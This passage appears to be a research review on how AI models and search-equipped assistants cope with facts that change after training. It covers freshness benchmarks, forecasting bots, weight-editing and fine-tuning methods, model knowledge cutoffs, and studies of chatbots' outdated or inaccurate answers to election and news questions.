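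Pham and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not reliably help. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3 answered 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% of the Seal-0 questions correctly, while the smaller o4-mini went from 6.3% to 5.4% to 4.5%. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning over poor search results gives misleading information more influence. But the differences are tiny. Of the 111 questions, o4-mini answered seven, six and five correctly, which is no evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy.

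In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.5% with its reasoning mode on and 83.0% with it off. The prompt asked for some reasoning before every action in both cases, so the comparison shows only that further reasoning helped little.

In *BlindToChange*, however, longer reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's answers to requests involving a death, mainly because the model searched for the change more often. When GPT-5.4 could search, longer reasoning also raised its score on Hu and colleagues' questions, almost half of which came from SealQA. Longer reasoning seems to help most when it leads to a search the agent would otherwise have skipped. It may also help newer models more than it helped o3.

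#### Scores from 2026

By 2026, models could answer many Seal-Hard questions without searching. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven model configurations without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.9%, compared with the 32.7% that o3 had scored with search. Even on questions with fast-changing answers, Gemini 3 Pro got 31.2% right.

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. From memory, GPT-4.1 answered 1.6% of the fast-changing questions correctly in the original study and 21.9% in the later one. The model presumably learned nothing new between the studies, so differences in the prompts, grading or updated reference answers probably explain the increase. These differences may have raised Gemini 3 Pro's score too. Still, SealQA has the same long-term problem as FreshQA. Its questions stay the same while newer models learn more of the answers.

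### Questions about facts that models can't have memorised

*LIVENEWSBENCH* avoids this problem by replacing the questions. Zhang and colleagues start from major events on Wikipedia's current events pages and collect articles about each one from about 100 established news outlets. They keep a question only if GPT-5.1, the model that wrote it, reaches the same answer in a separate attempt. A human reviewer then rejected about 15% of the questions that passed the automated checks. The best models score highly, which shows that agents can find and combine reports about well-covered events that happened after their training.

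*LiveBrowseComp* is much harder. Its 335 questions draw on databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. At least one clue in each question depends on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. They left out widely known events and any question that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

On *LiveBrowseComp*, eleven models with search scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on the older BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the *LiveBrowseComp* questions, so the new questions were not harder for people. They may still have been harder for agents, for example if the agents' search tool was worse than people at finding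 obscure recent pages.

The models' rankings also changed. DeepSeek V3.2 came last of the eleven on BrowseComp but sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*, and its score fell the least between the two. The researchers conclude that scores on older questions partly reflect how much a model already knows.

The researchers looked for more direct evidence in a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp questions, which let them control what a search could find. In one experiment, they removed every document that supported the correct answer. Without any search, six models had on average answered 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With the remaining documents to search, they answered only 6.2% correctly. The researchers see this as a failure to keep a correct answer when search finds no support for it. That judgement seems too harsh, because an agent shouldn't present an unsupported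 guess as fact. If the fact had changed, dropping the remembered answer would have been right.

The agents' queries are more worrying. The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries took it from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything retrieved, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search did return evidence for the correct answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An agent that looks up Hidalgo's birthplace is likewise following its own guess instead of letting the results change the search.

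The two tests suggest that newness alone is not the main obstacle. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% on recent news with Zhang and colleagues' tool, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on recent obscure facts. Many pages repeat the important details of major news, so an agent still has a good chance of finding them after a poor first query.

Both tests exclude answers that are likely to change, so neither measures how well an agent replaces an old fact with a new one. The answer to a *LiveBrowseComp* question can even be old. One question uses a software vulnerability from 2026 as a clue to another vulnerability, and the answer is the year 2020. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) also builds its questions from recent, little-covered facts. It has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and its fully automated procedure can replace them as they become too familiar. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension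 of their own test with answers that change as events unfold.

### Forecasting as a test of current knowledge

Forecasting gives a more favourable picture of what agents can do with current information. An agent can't look up the answer, because the event hasn't happened yet, but it needs to know the current situation. One question in *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. A model that knew only the sales figures in its training data would be at a clear disadvantage to someone who followed the news.

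*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points a year earlier and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

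The tie applies only to the best bots as a team. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals. In the spring comparison, the bot team was made up of the bots that had finished in the top ten. If the summer team was also chosen after the results were known, its score would overstate its skill, because some bots finish near the top partly through luck.

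The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But the institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how well they would do on newer questions.

Search appears to account for much of the bots' success. *Automated Oracle*, by accelxr, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it, on questions from live prediction markets. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Always giving the actual outcome a 40% chance would produce about the same score as the system without search, and always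 giving it about 68% would match the score with search. Some of the improvement may come from finding other people's predictions instead of news about the event itself.

Metaculus also surveyed the builders of the spring bots. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers 48 of them, advises developers to work more on research features than on reasoning features, and to add good web scraping (automatic collection of text from web pages). The advice rests partly on Metaculus's sense of where the field is heading, and some of the survey's correlations may be noise.

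Forecasting questions are easier than everyday requests in that their wording makes the need for current information obvious, and developers can have the bot search every time. The question about Tesla, for example, names the quarter, so the bot doesn't have to work out that the figures it remembers are old.

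## Updating the weights instead of, or alongside, retrieval

Few everyday requests contain as clear a hint as the question about Tesla. When a user wants mayors to sign a pledge, the model's first suggestions come from its weights, as does the assumption that those people are still in office. In *BlindToChange*, most failures involving deaths occurred because the agents never ran the relevant search, so a better search tool would not have helped. A model that had learned of Grégoire's election in training could suggest Grégoire without checking, and would use the right name in any later searches.

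Newer weights could also help after a search. Xie and colleagues found that models often went back to a remembered answer when at least one passage supported it. If the remembered answer is current, a model with this habit would tend to follow the new page over the old one.

### Editing, fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Developers can update a model without retraining it from scratch. The most targeted method is fact editing. ROME, a 2022 method, changes one feed-forward layer so that the subject's name retrieves a new fact. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers, which lets it insert many facts at once. WISE keeps the original weights, stores its edits in a separate copy of part of the model, and uses a rule to choose between the two.

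Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains the model on new examples but leaves the original weights fixed. For a matrix of weights W, it learns two much smaller matrices, B and A, and uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

Continued pretraining resumes the model's original training on new text. It usually changes all the weights and costs the most.

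The main risk with all these methods is forgetting. An update can also replace a fact that is still needed. After Grégoire's election, for example, an updated model should name him as the current mayor of Paris but still answer correctly when asked who was mayor in 2020.

### A test with dated facts

Liu and colleagues, who compiled the list of the world's richest people, compared several of these methods with retrieval. They used language models to extract 513 dated facts from Wikipedia, covering January 2024 to October 2025 and subjects such as company leadership, sports transfers and disease outbreaks. They then wrote three kinds of question about them, mostly with language models, and checked the questions by hand:

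- 513 questions need one dated fact, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025.
- 218 need several facts about one entity, such as everyone who was the richest person at some point in 2024.
- 59 need facts about several entities, such as which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk the title in September 2025.

Another 111 questions are about events before 2024, and 817 common-sense questions from an existing test check for wider damage. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data all ended in 2023. They applied editing and LoRA only to the Llama model. Ordinary RAG retrieved four facts per question, and a multi-step version could search again. The table gives the Llama model's exact-match scores.

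| Accuracy (%) | One dated fact | Several facts, one entity | Several entities | Before 2024 | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| RAG | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 45.4 |
| Multi-step RAG | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 6.3 | 48.0 |
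| Chronos | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

Editing failed to teach the model the new facts. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model got fewer of them right than before, and it also lost many of its correct answers about the past. Liu and colleagues point out that editing methods generally suit isolated changes and repeated edits can interfere with one another. WISE avoided this loss of correct answers, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

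In one example, researchers asked the model edited with WISE who the richest person was on five dates in 2024. It answered Musk every time and was right for two of the dates. The researchers conclude that the latest edit had overwritten the earlier ones. But Musk was also the richest person when the model's training data ended, and WISE hardly changed the scores overall, so the edits may simply have failed.

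LoRA taught the model most of the single facts and came within about 9 percentage points of RAG. However, it correctly answered only 9 of the 218 questions that needed several facts about one entity. The model could often recall who held a title on a given date but could not list everyone who had held it that year. Exact match is a harsh test of such lists, but RAG answered 87 correctly under the same scoring.

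### Why retrieval did worse on the past

With RAG, accuracy on questions about the years before 2024 fell from 46.0% to 10.8% for the Llama model and from 61.3% to 9.9% for GPT-4o. These drops are more likely due to the design of the test than to retrieval interfering with old knowledge.

The store held only facts from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues instructed the models to answer using only what they retrieved. In one question, they asked who was the richest person in March 2014. The answer is Bill Gates, but the search could return only people who held the title ten years later, so a model that followed the instruction could not answer correctly.

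Another of the study's results supports this explanation. In the researchers' system, Chronos, the model writes down relevant facts from memory. Without that step, GPT-4o's score on the historical questions fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The models evidently still had the old facts but had to be allowed to use them. A store that also covered earlier years would presumably have helped too.

The loss with LoRA is better evidence of forgetting, because no retrieved facts interfered. The Llama model's accuracy fell by about 11 points on the historical questions and 5 on the common-sense ones.

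### Putting the facts on a timeline

Chronos changes how a model retrieves and organises facts, without changing its weights:

1. The model picks out the entities in the question and the period it covers.
2. The system searches for each entity separately, using the time-aware ranking formula described earlier.
3. It arranges the retrieved facts by date. The model adds relevant facts from before 2024 if the question's period calls for them.
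4. The model looks for missing information and either supplies further facts or writes another query.
5. The system links the events that involve the same entity. The model then answers from the overall timeline and from a separate history of each entity.

For the question about Musk losing the title of richest person, the search found that Larry Ellison became the richest person on 10 September 2025 and that Oracle's share price jumped to $328 the same day. The fact connecting these two, that Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977, came from the model's memory.

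With Chronos, the Llama model's accuracy on questions about several entities rose from 17.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's rose from 25.4% to 71.2%. When the researchers removed the separate histories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.8%, which is 12 fewer correct answers out of 59.

Chronos's advantage over ordinary RAG may not come entirely from its timeline. Ordinary RAG made one search and retrieved four facts, while Chronos searched for each entity and retrieved eight in the Oracle example. Its advantage over multi-step RAG, which could also gather more facts, was smaller but still large (with Llama, 61.0% compared with 32.2%).

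The store was also much cleaner than the web. Every entry was a short, dated statement, so Chronos didn't have to work out when a page was written or whether its claims were still true. The models also date from 2024. On questions that needed one fact, GPT-4o already scored 93.4% with multi-step RAG, compared with 96.3% with Chronos. A current search agent might organise the evidence well enough by itself that Chronos would help much less.

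### Training on many versions of the same facts

How a model encounters a fact in training greatly affects how well it learns it, so LoRA's poor results on combined questions don't mean that weights are a bad place for new facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material. The model first proposed ways to study a document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or testing itself. It then applied each one to the document, and the researchers trained a model on the results.

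They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of documents: the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions, and companies' financial reports. Each row of the table except the first and last is for a model trained on about 4 billion words.

| Training material | Wikipedia questions (%) | Looking up financial facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
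| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| None, but with the right document supplied | 65.9 | 84.7 |

A model trained with a version of Active Reading tailored to the type of test scored 66.3% on the Wikipedia questions, about the same as the original model when given the right document. But the original model was weak at using documents; a larger, instruction-tuned Llama model scored 90.6% when given the right one. On the full set of financial questions, many of which also required reasoning, supplying the document worked much better than training (44.4% compared with 26.8%).

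This level of recall took four billion words of text, more than a million for each Wikipedia question. Adding more articles to the training material lowered recall of the original ones, even when the whole collection was less than 2% of Wikipedia.

Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by making larger changes to the weights at each step and mixing in general text like that used in the original training. In the largest of these experiments, only 5,000 of the 200,000 training steps used the target articles. The other 195,000 were split evenly between general text and study material from the rest of Wikipedia. Protecting what a model already knows can therefore take far more training than adding the new facts.

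Some of the less successful versions gave plausible but wrong answers. When asked who won a computing award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A model that confuses years this way could still give an outdated answer after learning the current one.

The researchers applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles in English Wikipedia. They trained a model on 8 trillion tokens, half of them general text. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. A Llama model about 50 times larger scored 17.1%. On Natural Questions, which covers better-known facts, its score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%.

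The Wikipedia results are mainly evidence about recall. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because models would already have seen its facts several times in training. Helping a model recall a half-learned fact may be easier than replacing a fact repeated on thousands of old pages, and the study did not test replacement.

### Keeping new knowledge in a separate module

A developer could avoid damaging the original weights by storing new knowledge in an additional set of weights. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-parameter memory. The term covers only weights that stay separate from the original model during use, so it includes a detachable LoRA adapter but not full fine-tuning.

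Some of these modules are created before the model is deployed, and others while it is answering questions. One method, Doc2LoRA, converts a document into a LoRA adapter in a single pass. Such modules can remove the need to reprocess the same long document for every question, but retrieved text is easier for people to inspect and correct.

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, trained a module called ResMem to reproduce some of the effect of retrieval. They used two copies of the same model, Mistral 7B. One read a piece of Wikipedia text together with related passages from a search, and the other read the text alone. The module learned to adjust the second copy's predictions to match the first's. Afterward, the model used the module without searching:

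adjusted score = original score + γ × module's correction

Each possible next token has its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The module has about 1.5 billion weights, and the original model does not change.

Across five sets of questions, ResMem raised average exact match from 25.9% to 26.7% and F1 from 32.8% to 34.5%. In a separate count that used one value of γ for all 38,627 questions, it corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.84 percentage points. An earlier module, MLP Memory, corrected 633 wrong answers and made 482 right ones wrong.

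On three of the question sets, ResMem outscored ordinary retrieval by an average of 6 points. But retrieval was unusually weak there. It used a keyword search, which lowered the model's exact-match score from 30.0% to 24.5%.

ResMem learned from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, so the study didn't test facts newer than the model. In principle, a developer could replace the module every month without changing the main model, much as Lewis and colleagues swapped one Wikipedia index for another. The small gains so far are not strong evidence that this would work.

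The rule that protects correct answers could also protect outdated ones. Suppose the original model assigns Hidalgo 20 times the probability it assigns Grégoire as mayor. Han and colleagues used a γ of 0.3 when they counted corrected and spoiled answers. At that value, under their formula for a module that has learned its target perfectly, the answer would change only if the target gave Grégoire more than about 1,090 times Hidalgo's probability (20^(0.7/0.3)). A higher γ would make the answer easier to change but would probably spoil more correct answers.

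### How far current cutoffs trail releases

Most users get newer weights when a company releases a new model. In *How Stale Is Your AI?*, Jozefiak (2026) collected release dates for 20 models in September 2026 and found published cutoffs for only 10. The table includes seven of those 10, along with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Where a company gives only a month for the cutoff, the lag runs from the end of that month.

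| Model | Released | Published cutoff | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | January 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | January 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | May 2026 | 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 |
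| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | 3–4 |

The dates for Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* confirms that model's cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a June 2026 cutoff for Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so by early December 2026 the knowledge in all four was at least five months old.

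A new model doesn't always bring newer knowledge. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have a cutoff of January 2026. Companies can improve a model's reasoning and other skills without repeating the expensive first stage of training on more recent text.

A later published cutoff doesn't guarantee newer knowledge either. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, tested models with multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and estimated each model's cutoff from the date at which its errors rose. The estimate for GPT-5.4 matched OpenAI's published date. But Opus 5, whose published cutoff is May 2026, seemed to have no more knowledge than models with a January cutoff. It also lacked knowledge of newer software package versions.

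Shankar presents these results as estimates, and a quiz can miss some of what a model has learned. If the estimates are right, the effective lag for Opus 5 was nearly six months instead of two. Its published cutoff is well after Grégoire's election on 29 March, but the model might still name Hidalgo as mayor.

### What more frequent retraining would change

The knowledge in a model continues to age until its replacement arrives. Fable 5's was about four months old at release and seven months old when Fable 5.1 came out. The formula used earlier for the age of an index gives a rough idea of what this means for facts that change at random:

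| Chance that the memory is outdated (%) | 7 months old | 2 months old | 1 week old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact changes once a week | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Fact changes once a year | 44 | 15 | 2 |
| Fact changes every four years | 14 | 4 | 0.5 |

Reducing the age of a model's knowledge from seven months to two would remove about two thirds of the outdated answers about facts that change once a year or less. It would make no practical difference for facts that change every week. Even if a company could keep the model's knowledge only a week old, most of its answers about those facts would be out of date.

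The table also assumes that a model learns every change before its cutoff and then gives the newest answer, which many models failed to do with Vietnam's provinces. Events shortly before the cutoff are another problem because people have had little time to write about them. Shankar gives the scarcity of recent events in training data as one reason models' knowledge fades gradually towards the cutoff instead of stopping abruptly.

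More frequent retraining would therefore shorten the period in which a model's assumptions can be wrong, but would not eliminate it. It would still help, because it would correct assumptions that the model would never have checked. An agent would also include fewer outdated names in its first suggestions, so it would need fewer searches to correct the rest.

Jozefiak takes the opposite view, arguing that search can never close the gap because the model learns nothing from the pages it reads. That is fair when the model would have to check a fact without being asked, since a model that reads about Grégoire in one conversation may suggest Hidalgo in the next. The problem matters much less when somebody asks directly who the mayor is, because the model can look up the answer each time.

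It is not yet clear how much newer weights improve a system that already has search. Liu and colleagues tested LoRA and RAG separately, and Lin and colleagues did not compare their models with a working retrieval system. A direct test would be to give two versions of a model with different cutoffs the same search tool, then make indirect requests that depend on changes between the two dates. The newer version should do better on those requests. Requests that depend on changes after both cutoffs would show whether it also does better on later changes.

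## How deployed assistants answer questions about current affairs

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a model's weights with a search tool and the company's instructions, and users see only the final answer. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven of these products on common voter questions. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

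### Voting rules before the midterms

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test that the consultancy Dewey Digital ran for a nonprofit. Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October these products had given 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. The products evidently searched regularly, although the average doesn't show whether a product searched for any particular answer.

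The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting rules were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. Not all of these errors would have mattered to a voter. Gardner estimates that 5.9% of answers could have made somebody miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

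Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports, for example, that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the true ones. The wrong dates could have come from Claude's memory, an old page or a misreading of the right page, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

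Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their research through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company's instructions can change how a model behaves, including how often it searches. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the developer interface with those on the web and found them similar. That answers the objection directly, but the comparison was internal. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

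Gardner's summary gives one combined figure for outdated and inaccurate answers, so we can't tell from it how many of the wrong answers were once correct.

### How many wrong answers were outdated

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group, tested six models with web search switched on in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In June 2026, the researchers asked the models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They wrote the questions after consulting election officials. A language model first flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers against official sources.

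In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated, and 6% were wrong in some other way. An answer counted as outdated if it presented an earlier election's arrangements, or a law that had recently changed, as current. Among the other errors, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November.

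DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers to 20% of its English questions, or about 30 of 150, while the other five models averaged about 3%. Judging by these percentages, it produced more than half of all the outdated answers. All six models had search available, so a low rate of outdated answers was achievable on these questions.

The grades don't show where the old information came from. DeepSeek could have remembered the 2024 election dates or found them on an outdated page. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to rerun the failed questions and supply the current official page, as Hu and colleagues did when they traced failures to individual steps.

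When the researchers asked the same questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or wrong ones rose from 12% to 18%. The voting rules were the same, so the age of the facts can't explain the drop. A shortage of Spanish pages might explain it, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers in Gardner's test were in Spanish. Much of the drop came from missing details, so the models may also write less careful answers in Spanish.

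Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete answers to 64% of the English questions, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. This does not settle Anthropic's dispute with the other testers, because de la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for every model except Muse Spark. They asked each question only once and chose states with lawsuits, past controversies or recent changes to voting rules, where outdated answers are more likely than in the country as a whole.

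#### Incomplete lists that pass a fact check

States United, a group that works on election issues, chose common voter questions for *AI and Elections* (2026) and compared the AI answers with official state sources. It found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of those from Google's AI Overviews in autumn 2025, and none in January and February 2026.

The two rounds differed in scope, with the first covering six states and the second only three. During the second round, Google also began to replace its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT continued to write full answers, so Google's change can't explain ChatGPT's improvement.

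An answer can be out of date without containing a false statement. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. States United classed these answers as incomplete, not inaccurate, because everyone named was a real candidate. Omissions were worst in Arizona, where candidates were still entering the race. Some of the lists may have been complete when their sources were written. Checking each name would not have shown that such a list was out of date.

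### New pages with false information

Researchers can sometimes trace an error in a deployed assistant's answers without seeing its search results. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had made up survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm's numbers appeared in 869 of the answers the group had already collected, about 0.6% of the total, on 15 of the 63 races.

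The assistants probably didn't get the numbers from memory, because Wedgewood published its first poll in June 2026 and most of the others in the autumn, after the latest cutoff that any of the companies had published. The citations suggest that the numbers came from sites that collect polls from many firms. All but 72 answers cited at least one of the eight main sites of this kind, including 481 that cited 270toWin, and none cited Wedgewood's own website.

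Retrieval worked in the narrow sense that the products found recent pages and repeated what was on them. Of 122 answers about Georgia's races, 34 described Wedgewood's poll as the most recent one. A fresher index or a stronger preference for new pages would not have helped. It would also be unfair to blame most of these errors on how the models read the pages, because The New York Times had included the firm's polls in its collection too.

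The products still differed widely. Copilot repeated the numbers in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258 and Claude in 147, while Gemini did so in only 13. Gemini may have used better sources or may quote individual polls less often.

Schaul and Duncan (2026), reporters at The Washington Post, found a similar problem in a larger task. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, they had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, then analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. Many of the errors came from inaccurate websites that also appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot. The chatbots also failed 48% of the time to identify the congressional district, which they needed to list the right House candidates.

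One remedy is to bypass the open web. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show voting information from the organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from The Associated Press, starting that autumn. This resembles the curated collection of current law that did much better than web search on legal questions. But Schaul and Duncan found significant errors even though both OpenAI and Anthropic had such partnerships. A trusted source of polling places and deadlines can't correct a list of candidates if the source doesn't contain one, or if the product doesn't use the source.

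### News questions and their sources

The broadest test of assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists graded the answers.

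*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with their sources. It also reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, a category that combines outdated information with invented details. The share of answers that were merely outdated must therefore be below 20%, but the headline figures don't give it separately.

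The 45% is also a poor measure of factual error because it counts sourcing problems too. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. An answer can name the right mayor and still cite a page that doesn't mention the election. The assistants were graded on their sources, which suggests that they generally had search available, but the grades can't show whether a wrong fact came from a retrieved page or from memory.

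beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* notes some improvement since an earlier BBC test, although error rates were still high. There seems to be no published repeat from 2026. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from Germany's international broadcaster, mentions that the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis.

#### Finding an article from its own words

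An older test comes closer to measuring search on its own. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested eight AI tools with live search. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked it to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

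The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that assistants gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. Perplexity did best and was wrong 37% of the time. ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. The assistants often guessed instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

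Outdated memory mostly doesn't explain these failures, since the excerpt supplied the exact words to search for and an ordinary Google search could find the articles. The tools could have failed for other reasons. Some publishers blocked AI crawlers, some tools cited copies of an article on other sites, and some made up web addresses, which is an error in writing the answer. Licensing deals with news sources did not guarantee accurate citations either.

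The test is now mainly of historical interest. The Next Web writes that the numbers have not improved, but it cites a later study of how accurately chatbots answer news questions, which is a different task. The best chatbots did very well in the test on each day's news described earlier, but they could answer those questions from any reliable report, so they could still be bad at identifying a particular article.

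### Resisting false claims

Deployed assistants can also do better than the search engines they might replace. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a comparison by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, then compared the responses. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

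A chatbot can compare the pages a search returns and explain that one is wrong, whereas a search engine may simply list the false page with the others. The chatbot may also have learned in training that a story is false, which would make it less likely to repeat the story from a bad page. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the poor results of the AI summaries suggest that adding a language model to a search engine isn't enough.

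Rejecting false claims is different from knowing about recent changes. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked their six models leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, such as claims of tampering with voter rolls. In English, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them by hand. Yet four of the same models failed to answer about a third or more of the ordinary voting questions accurately and completely. Many of the false claims concerned past controversies and had already been debunked in print, while the ordinary questions often depended on a recent change in one state's law.

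### Why these are not error rates in ordinary use

Tests on chosen questions don't measure how often assistants make errors in ordinary use, and error rates vary widely even among tests about elections. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Experts judged the answers, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author was one of those experts.

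| Test | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | Elections in the news | Any factual error | Nearly 36 |
| Gardner | Voting rules, from common Google searches | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9 |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten higher-risk states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12 |
| States United, early 2026 | Common voter questions in three states | Verifiable factual error | 0 |

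The tests used different products and took place at different times, but the choice of questions alone could produce large differences in their error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets the date of the election wrong 1% of the time and a county's deadline for postal votes wrong 30% of the time. The error rate would be 15.5% on a test with equal numbers of both questions, but 3.9% in ordinary use if nine out of ten users asked for the date and the rest asked for the deadline.

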